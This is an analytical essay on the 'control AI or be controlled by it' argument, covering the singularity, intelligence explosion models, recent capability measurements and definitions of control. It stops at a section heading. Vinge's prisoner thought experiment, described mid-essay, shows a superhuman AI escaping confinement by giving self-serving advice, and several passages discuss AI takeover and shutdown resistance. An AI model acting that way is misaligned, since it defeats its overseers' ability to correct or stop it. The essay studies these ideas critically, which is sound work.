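# Control AI or be controlled by it: the singularity argument and when humans must decide

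## The argument in five premises and where it was first made

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that tries to build machines that can do what otherwise takes human thought. Some writers have argued, since long before any such machine worked, that machines will one day surpass the people who make them, that people will then either control the machines or be controlled by them, and that the outcome depends on what people do beforehand. Recent versions of the argument add that people might keep up with machines by merging with them, through brain implants or changes to their own biology, and that they should decide whether they want this while they still can.

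Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, a longtime senior executive at Microsoft, gave the argument this form in Time in November 2024. Their essay accompanied *Genesis* (2024), a book they had written with the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, who died a year before it came out. They expected the first artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, within "four years or so". They asked, "Will we become more like AI, or will AI become more like us?" They argued that if people are unwilling or unable to become more like AI, they must find ways to make AI more like people "while we are still able", because in as little as five years "we may no longer have a choice".

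That last sentence is narrower than it sounds out of context. It follows a question about whether people are ready for AIs that act in the physical world as well as the digital one. Strictly, then, Schmidt and Mundie expect humans to lose control over the arrival of such systems by about the end of 2029. The phrase "while we are still able" makes it easy to read the passage as a larger claim, that the choice between the two roads itself expires.

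The systems in question grow out of present AI models, which are very large mathematical functions that developers fit to enormous amounts of text, code and images until they can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. An agent is such a model with tools attached, such as a web browser or a command line, that works step by step towards a goal with little or no supervision. In Noema's interview *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, Schmidt put the limit at the point where many people's agents start to work together in ways that humans cannot follow, and asked whether people should then unplug the computer.

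### The five premises

Schmidt and Mundie did not lay the argument out step by step. Spelled out, it takes five premises:

1. AI will soon surpass humans: some AI systems will far exceed the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks (the usual word for such a system is superintelligence).
2. The more capable party ends up in control, unless the weaker party has secured control first.
3. No third arrangement is stable. A sharing of control, or a balance between the two sides, sooner or later tips over.
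4. Humans must therefore secure control before AI surpasses them, because afterwards they will lack the means.
5. Integration with machines is a way to secure it.

The conclusion is that people should decide, deliberately and now, whether, when, how and how quickly to integrate with machines.

Here, control means the ongoing ability to set what a system does, check it, and correct or stop it even when it tends to do otherwise. Human–machine integration means any lasting connection between a person's thinking and a machine. It ranges from constant use of a phone assistant, through brain–computer interfaces (devices that link the brain to a computer by reading signals from it or writing signals to it), to uploading, the still hypothetical copying of a mind into a computer. People who speak of "merging" usually mean the far end of that range.

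Only premise 5 mentions integration. The other four imply that people must secure control over AI in time, by whatever means will work, and a person could accept that conclusion without ever considering brain implants. The urgency comes from the word "soon" in premise 1. Without that word, people would still need to secure control, but the argument wouldn't indicate by when.

Kissinger and his co-authors used a historical example to support the idea that capability brings control. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) highlights their story of the Spanish conquistadors who invaded present-day Mexico in 1519, and whom the ruling Aztecs seem to have misjudged. The story illustrates well enough how people can be unprepared for a stronger arrival, but it is weak evidence that capability brings control, because the Spanish owed much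 of their victory to smallpox and many thousands of local allies, neither of which had anything to do with being cleverer.

Schmidt and Mundie would probably not accept premise 3 as it stands. In Time, they call "coexistence and coevolution" with AI more likely than extinction or loss of control, though "if and only if we act now". Whether coexistence is a real third arrangement depends on which side could stop the other once it is in place, which they do not settle.

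Their second road, making AI more like people, would deliver alignment, a match between what an AI system aims at and what the people concerned want. But an aligned system could still be one that nobody could stop if it changed. Schmidt and Mundie recognise this problem and answer it with more AI, writing that people "would almost certainly have to rely on AI itself to control AI". *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, a long and friendly review by Ralph Losey, quotes the book's view that only AI can manage some of the risks of AI, at least in diplomacy and defence. The Washington Times (2024), reporting from an advance copy, quotes the book's unwillingness to "rely solely on the supposition that machines will tame themselves". Both positions can hold if people keep some control over the supervising AI. It is hard to say what that control would consist of, and the same difficulty arises in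 nearly every version of the argument.

### Deciding soon and integrating soon

Someone who accepts all five premises has a reason to decide early, but not yet a reason to join with machines early. Under premise 5, integration is one way to secure control, but there may be others, and a person could consider it promptly and still reject it.

Kissinger and his co-authors did more or less this. They asked people to start thinking now about their role on a planet where, as The Washington Times quotes them, humans "will no longer be the only or even the principal actors", and they allowed that people might have to consider engineering their own biology. But they called extreme self-redesign "generally undesirable" and, in a passage that Losey reproduces, warned against reckless attempts at "premature coevolution". They feared that humanity would split into several lines, "some infinitely more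 powerful than others", and that people whose mental powers came from AI would depend on a "foreign" intelligence in body and mind and find it hard to give up. They treated the choice as urgent and, for the present, favored changing the machines.

There is reason to decide early even if the decision is to wait, because integration in the loose sense goes ahead without one. Schmidt and Mundie point out that smartphones and social media algorithms have already shaped people's thoughts and values and become "intellectual prostheses", and this happened without a vote. A society that hasn't decided on closer forms of integration will get whichever ones sell. Opponents of merging therefore have as much reason as enthusiasts to want an early decision.

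If premise 5 were instead that integration is the only way to keep control, and that it must be complete before AI pulls ahead, then the need to decide soon would also be a need to integrate soon. Some advocates of merging talk as though this stronger premise were true. It is a much larger claim than the one in the list, and it needs its own evidence about what integration can do and how long it takes.

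### Butler, Turing and Good

Most parts of the argument are old. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch signed "Cellarius". It applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler wrote that machines descend from simpler machines, selected for their usefulness to man much as animals are shaped by natural selection. He also wrote that they were acquiring a self-regulating power that would be to them what intellect has been to humans. Eventually, he predicted, man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

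Butler expected the machines to be kind masters. They would need people to build, feed and repair them, much as farmers need their cattle, and he thought the two sides' interests would be inseparable until machines could reproduce without help. He described people becoming subservient "day by day", without a battle, as more of them spend their lives tending machines. This is now called gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of people's ability to steer their own future, and it can happen even if no machine has a mind of its own.

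His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If anyone called this impossible, he wrote, that would only prove "that the mischief is already done". It is hard to know how seriously he meant any of this, since he closes by presenting the subject "gratis" to the members of the local Philosophical Society. People still make the same inference, but being unable to abolish something, as we are with wheat, does not mean being governed by it. Dependence removes the option of stopping altogether, but people may still be able to decide what the thing does and correct it when it goes wrong, which are also parts of control.

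Alan Turing, a mathematician and a founder of computer science, referred listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had expanded his letter, in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. In the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), machines surpass people by thinking. They do not die, and they can sharpen their wits by talking to one another. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, quotes Turing's prediction that machine thinking, once begun, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people would "have to expect the machines to take control". The passage contains premise 2 in its simplest form. Turing moves from outstripping to control with a "therefore" and gives no separate reason for the step.

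I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the mechanism. Muehlhauser records that by 1959 Good was writing that a capable enough machine could be put to work designing a better one. Good gave the full version in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement.

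Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided "that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to ...". People often quote only the first half of that sentence. The second half makes safety depend on advice from the machine that needs controlling, and people could trust that advice only if the machine were already well disposed to them. Sixty years later, Schmidt and Mundie's plan to control AI with AI has the same circular problem. Good's paper nevertheless opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

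### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, was the first to combine nearly all of the premises, and he added the one about integration. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his first attempt at the idea in print. He gave the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

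In the abstract, Vinge predicted that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that period remain. He called the event the Singularity and considered the superhuman mind its essential feature, whereas Ray Kurzweil later focused on the acceleration of technology in general.

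Vinge based his dates on progress in computer hardware. He saw four ways to a superhuman mind: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and a biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the machines of the day might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge took this possibility seriously and described what failure would look like. Hardware performance would level off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the design of such complicated chips,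 and the world would have very powerful machines that never woke up.

Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines physically or by strict rules, and using their results. Vinge answered with a thought experiment about a person locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to free the prisoner. Ten years of the prisoner's thought would take a little over five minutes of the masters' time. This prisoner is only a fast human, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, as ours differs from a dog's. Vinge remarked that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without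 arriving at one human insight.

The thought experiment is vivid, but it has two weaknesses. Speed gives the prisoner more time to prepare, but no extra attempts if the masters read only one message a day. Vinge also assumes the wish to escape by asking readers to picture themselves in the house, and the story doesn't show whether an artificial mind would have that wish.

Vinge argued that built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than one without them, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous product. He used the same reasoning against prohibition. Even if every government understood the threat and lived "in deadly fear of it", he argued, work would continue, because advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that a ban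 "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge's argument depends heavily on that "someone else". It is strong against a ban by one or a few countries, since the others would carry on and profit. Against a ban that all the capable parties joined and could check, it has force only if some of them would cheat and get away with it. Vinge does not discuss the inspection and enforcement this would depend on. His case against safe rules also depends on "someone else", because if developers could agree to accept a loss of performance, the less able but safer machine would have a market.

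Vinge argued that a superintelligent machine nobody could control would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome, given the many ways people treat animals. But he also thought that because people set off the singularity, they are free to arrange its initial conditions, as with an avalanche, even if it is unclear which nudge would be the right one.

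The nudge he explored was intelligence amplification, which meant raising human ability with technology instead of building a separate superhuman mind. He favoured it mainly because it looked easier. The hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans, so building up from there ought to be simpler than first working out what people are and then making machines with all the same qualities. It was also already happening, mostly unnoticed, whenever someone improved access to information. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

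Much of what he proposed was modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, decision software to take guidance from its user as well as give it, and people to have portable access to networks. He expected the Internet, used as a joint human and machine tool, to advance fastest and perhaps to bring about the Singularity first. Direct links to the brain came further down the list. He noted that a link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, if a vast web of electrodes could be placed precisely enough. Musk's later case for brain implants also depends on how much data such a link can carry.

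Vinge did not ask for less AI research or claim that amplification was safe. He had hoped that the discussion would turn up "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", but he ended up sure only that people should consider his proposals and that they might provide more options. One of his early readers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved in conditions where losing a competition could mean death, and Vinge thought that a mind built from nothing might be gentler than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He therefore had doubts about premise 5 when he introduced it. Others have since put it forward with more confidence, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in a 2017 essay on merging with machines.

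## What "singularity" means and whether one is approaching

Premise 1 is that AI will soon surpass humans. Writers often call this event the singularity, usually meaning the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and drives change that people can no longer predict or steer. But the word covers at least three different ideas, and evidence for one can count against another.

### Three ideas under one name

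Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, separated the three in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

The idea of an intelligence explosion rests on Good's claim that smarter minds would make still smarter ones. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

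Yudkowsky credits Vinge with the idea of an "event horizon", a limit to prediction. The core claim is that a world containing minds smarter than ours would differ in kind from the present one. The stronger version is that nobody could predict what such a mind would do without being just as smart, so we cannot predict anything about the future once such minds exist.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of accelerating change. In this view, advances in technology speed up further advances, so the next few decades should bring more change than the last few did. The strong version of the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict when a given technology will arrive.

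Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds, once they exist, will be predictable and won't speed up the trend.

*Three AI Futures*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, sets out Kurzweil's version of the singularity argument. He argues that the performance of information technology has doubled about every two years since the tabulating machines of around 1900, and that other technologies will continue the trend after silicon. By 2029, he expects a machine to pass a very demanding form of the Turing test that requires it to excel in all areas of human thought. He expects tiny robots to circulate in the human bloodstream by the late 2030s and the singularity to arrive by 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he describes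 the singularity as a complete merger of humans and machines.

Doubling every two years is roughly a thousandfold increase every twenty years. But an exponential curve has no special point, and it rises by the same percentage in 2045 as in 2044. The 2045 date is when the curve crosses a level that Kurzweil picked, and a different level would give a different date.

The article questions three of Kurzweil's assumptions. The first is that today's language models can grow into general intelligence even though they make things up. The second is that a new technology will always be ready when an old one reaches its limits. Kurzweil's dates depend heavily on this assumption, which is supported mainly by past successions. The third is that intelligence is computable, which the article doubts because nobody knows how to write down common sense or practical skill for a machine. This objection is weaker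 than it looks, because current systems learn a good deal from examples without anyone writing down the rules.

### A lasting disadvantage is enough

The argument about control depends on people falling behind AI in the abilities that decide who controls whom, and staying behind. This can happen slowly, without an intelligence explosion or Kurzweil's curve. Chess programs improved over several decades and overtook the world champion in the 1990s, and no human has caught up since.

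Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity within a finite time. Premise 1 requires only the weak kind, provided it lasts. Even prominent sceptics about the strong kind have accepted the weak kind. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, without runaway growth, and thought people might have to "program much of this painfully ourselves".

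The strong form of the limit to prediction would undercut the argument, because someone who can predict nothing about a world with superintelligence can't predict that humans would lose control in it. The core claim doesn't undercut it, because an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it aren't, just as a beginner can tell that a grandmaster will beat them without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play.

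An explosion would still make a great difference to how much time people have. The philosopher David Thorstad, the idea's most thorough recent critic, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an AI catastrophe is weaker without one. If AI improves slowly, rival projects can catch up, which makes it harder to show that a single system would dominate the world. If its powers are less extreme, it is harder to show that it could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its prospects. And if the danger is further off, later generations may be better informed and richer when they deal with it. Anyone who predicts a sudden takeover should answer these points. They are weaker objections to the slow loss of control that Butler described, which needs no dominant system, though the point about later generations does weaken the case for deciding now.

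Chalmers (2010) noted in *The Singularity* that a self-amplifying ability such as programming might grow explosively without improving the ability to solve social problems or wage war. Proponents of the control argument must therefore show that runaway progress in AI research would also spread to the abilities that matter for control.

### A one-line model of self-improvement

A simple equation makes clear what an explosion would take. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI system, on some scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

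dI/dt = kI^r

Here t is time in years, k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly the current level of intelligence affects the speed of improvement. If I starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, growth begins at 50% a year whatever the value of r.

| r | I after 2 years | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 |
| 2 | infinite | – |

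When r is below 1, intelligence grows by a smaller percentage each year. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the percentage rises each year, and I becomes infinite after 1/((r − 1)k) years, which is year two if r = 2 and year twenty if r = 1.1. No real quantity becomes infinite. Kendiukhov treats the infinity as a sign that an abrupt change of regime lies ahead, after which the equation no longer applies.

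Two opposing effects determine r. Better AI does more and better research, which raises r, but each discovery uses up one of the easier ideas, which lowers it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the intelligence explosion to a wide audience, expressed this as a fraction that Thorstad examines in detail. The speed of improvement equals the design effort that goes into AI divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of intelligence requires. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. Bostrom got explosive growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, which makes r 2. If recalcitrance instead rose with the square root of intelligence, r would be 0.5.

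The value of r is very hard to measure. As the table shows, values of 0.9 and 1.1 give almost the same result after two years but results that differ nearly eighteenfold after ten, so a short record of AI improving AI could fit either. Earlier records, from when humans do the engineering, don't help much. Kendiukhov points out that growth in that period looks exponential whatever the later feedback will be, because some value of k always fits the trend.

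His worked example shows how much depends on the assumption. He supposes that computers have a hundredth of the brain's processing power and double in performance every eighteen months. They match the brain after ten years and take over their own design, and their performance diverges about two years later. A tenfold error in the starting point moves the date by only about five years, but the whole example assumes that r is 2. Kendiukhov also shows that if the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, progress accelerates forever without ever becoming infinite.

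The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as Walsh and Chalmers both point out. If intelligence grows exponentially on one scale, it grows linearly on the logarithm of that scale, and neither scale is obviously correct. Chalmers suggests keeping to scales that match people's intuitive idea of intelligence. That is sensible, but intuition gives little guidance on whether one superhuman system is twice as intelligent as another.

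### The case for doubt and the replies to it

Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion carefully. He expects human-level AI, then "AI+", smarter than the smartest person, and then "AI++", as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Human-level AI leads to AI+ because methods such as machine learning can be extended once they work. AI+ leads to AI++ by Good's reasoning. Each step has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate prevention stops it.

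The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is roughly the claim that r doesn't fall below 1. If every generation improves on its predecessor by 10%, the forty-ninth has more than a hundred times the original intelligence. If the gains halve instead, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

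Walsh thought that most AI systems had so far improved easily at first and with great difficulty later. Thorstad gathers evidence that research in general follows the same pattern. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because labour and capital increased enormously, while research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold. He adds that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them.

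Thorstad gives a good example of how a fast-growing curve can mislead. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve, the kind the model gives for r = 2, and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

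All this is a strong reason not to assume that r stays high on its own. But it doesn't show that r is below 1 for AI, because Thorstad's claim, as he says himself, is about what a fixed amount of research effort yields. The chip industry kept its doubling by adding effort faster than ideas ran out. That took more engineers and money, whereas a company with a capable AI researcher can add effort by running more copies of it, if the company has enough chips.

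Thorstad next discusses bottlenecks, including chips. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build even with better software. Physics also limits hardware, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across and circuits overheat when too much energy passes through them.

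Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* contains the best reply to the claim that a software bottleneck would rule out an intelligence explosion. Software improvements could feed back into AI on their own. If that loop is too weak to cause an explosion, AI might also improve the design of chips, and later their production, and the combined loops could still be strong enough. The doubters would still be partly right, because building a new chip factory takes far longer than training a new model, so people would have more warning.

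Thorstad's other main argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The chess example supports him less than it seems to, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. Linear rating gains were also enough for computers to surpass human players permanently.

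Several of Walsh's other arguments also count against an intelligence explosion but not against a lasting human disadvantage. He argues that speed alone isn't intelligence, that intelligence may have natural limits, and that no computer of the usual kind, however powerful, can solve certain mathematical problems. People can't solve those problems either, so they don't affect the comparison between humans and machines. Walsh says the natural limits could be close to human intelligence but aren't necessarily.

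An argument Walsh considered one of his strongest has held up less well. He wrote that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning, and that speech recognition had improved enormously because people, not speech systems, had improved the methods of deep learning. That was true in 2016. AI systems now write a large part of the code that AI companies use to build their successors, so the question has become how much this contributes to improving AI.

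Chalmers himself regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He defended proportionality by arguing that a small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, was enough to separate designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, before the easy ideas had been used up, and that many contemporaries more intelligent than Turing couldn't have designed a computer. Thorstad's argument is stronger here. But Chalmers also points out that he needs proportionality to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. He thought that if anything stopped an explosion, it would most likely be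 a choice by people, or by the machines, not to continue.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In the same data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. METR has since corrected recent values downward by up to 20%, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

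The series has since reached the limit of METR's tests. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The series therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since then.

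Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. The horizon of the leading systems has grown exponentially on METR's scale, while their score on Epoch's has risen in nearly a straight line. This is the problem of scale that Walsh and Chalmers raised.

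Neither curve can be used to estimate r, because AI companies were increasing their inputs the whole time, and an explosion would have to continue without those increases. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

AI's contribution to AI research is more direct evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to an index of AI-led research that Anthropic published in September, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The share of code is an even weaker measure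 of the pace of discovery, because research involves more than writing code.

Results from outside the companies are more modest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had sped up the training 33-fold in 82 steps. Each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already optimised program and let them spend up to $10,000, but they contributed little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, to capture the common observation that agents contribute to advanced research but pick only the low-hanging fruit.

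*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by a group of economists and METR researchers, is the most complete attempt to put these pieces together. It examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computing power, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of further progress rises when the level of algorithms rises by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates, and if it is below 1, growth fizzles out. It plays the same role as r in the simple model.

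They break the feedback into three factors that researchers can try to measure separately: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI improves, and how much AI's capabilities improve when algorithms do. For acceleration to sustain itself, the product of the three must exceed 1. They estimate that it does if each additional point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Gains reported by engineers suggest about 9% per point since coding agents came into use, or about three-fifths of that threshold. They also find that the figure has been rising lately.

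This is the best available answer, but it is very uncertain. The calculation depends on yearly progress in algorithms, and published estimates of that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because they cover different scales and stages of training. Nobody outside the companies has any data on how much of their research budgets goes to running AI researchers. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They think the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible.

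If the threshold is crossed, the acceleration could still be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others. Software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can only get twice as fast, and progress is then limited by the parts that AI doesn't help with. They also separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The narrow abilities might accelerate without the broad ones, perhaps in fields such as coding and mathematics where a machine can easily check the answers. This is Chalmers's worry about correlated abilities in a form that companies could measure. For the argument about control, it means that even a confirmed acceleration in AI research wouldn't show whether machines were also getting better at strategy, persuasion or running an organisation.

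### Forecasts of arrival

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects fast progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and kept doubling at that pace, it would reach a month of full-time work around the middle of 2027 and a year in the second half of 2028. This is only an extrapolation, and it starts where METR's tests stop being reliable. The horizon also describes tasks, mostly in software, that an AI system completes half the time. A system could do all of them and still be worse than people at much else.

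The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of experts and people with strong records in forecasting contests give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Walsh's 2016 estimate, which works out to 2046 to 2056, falls in the same range.

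Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine could surpass people in the abilities that matter for control well before then, because it wouldn't need to excel at literary translation or primary school teaching, so the institute's dates are probably too late for premise 1. But they may be too early in another respect, because premise 1 is about systems that far exceed the best people, which is a higher standard than outperforming most professionals.

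The rest of the gap comes from a real disagreement about whether recent progress will continue. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which gives some reason to lean towards earlier dates. But benchmarks cover the kinds of work in which AI has improved fastest, so an expert could underestimate progress on them and still be right that the remaining occupations will take decades.

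## What it means to control an AI system, and why capability might bring control

Premise 2 is that the more capable party ends up in control unless the weaker party has secured control first. People use "control" for everything from steering a car to owning a majority of a company's shares, and the premise is much more plausible for some of these meanings than for others, though it looks obvious when the meaning is left vague.

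### What control consists of

The most demanding part of control, as defined earlier, is being able to correct or stop a system even when it tends not to do what people want. While a system does what people want anyway, they can't find out whether they could have made it do something else.

*Control Inversion* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, sets five requirements for controlling an AI system. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties loss of control to the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. It doesn't list understanding, though someone who can't tell what a system is doing won't know when to shut it down.

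An off switch is also useless if the system can talk people out of pressing it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) addresses this by defining "shutdown instructability", a form of corrigibility. A corrigible system follows a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. The paper proves that a system with shutdown instructability shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its users.

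A different approach starts from what people want to keep doing. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it. They think control has four requirements:

- being able to set goals and change them;
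- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose goals fit together well enough.

On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake AI-generated evidence. Such courts may no longer be able to do their job, even though no AI is running them. "Control AI or be controlled by it" leaves this possibility out. Chin and colleagues also argue that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. That may be true of weak systems, but with a much more capable system, people could do this only if it didn't interfere.

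The earlier definition suits control over a particular AI system, while the one from Chin and colleagues suits people's control over their own future, the control they lose when they are disempowered.

Control differs from alignment, oversight, influence and ownership, though each can look like it. Suppose a city uses an AI system to run its water supply. The system is aligned if it aims at the clean, cheap water that residents want. The city has oversight if engineers read the logs and test the water. Residents have influence if their complaints tend to change how the system works, and the city owns the system if it holds the title to the software. Even with all four in place, the city doesn't control the system if nobody at the waterworks can make it close a valve that it keeps open.

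Writers on AI often treat some of these concepts as the same. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises work on human oversight for failing to distinguish it from control, and attributes to the EU's AI Act the claim that oversight lets people regulate what a system decides. Oversight does that only if the overseers can act on what they see. A well-known account of *Meaningful human control* requires that the system respond to all the human reasons that matter in the situation, and that each of its decisions trace back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. Those are sensible conditions for alignment and responsibility, but neither requires that anyone be able to stop the system.

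Alignment matters more when people can't control a system. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people who start a machine too fast for them to interfere with "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. Even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond control, as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges.

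### "Please stop the car!"

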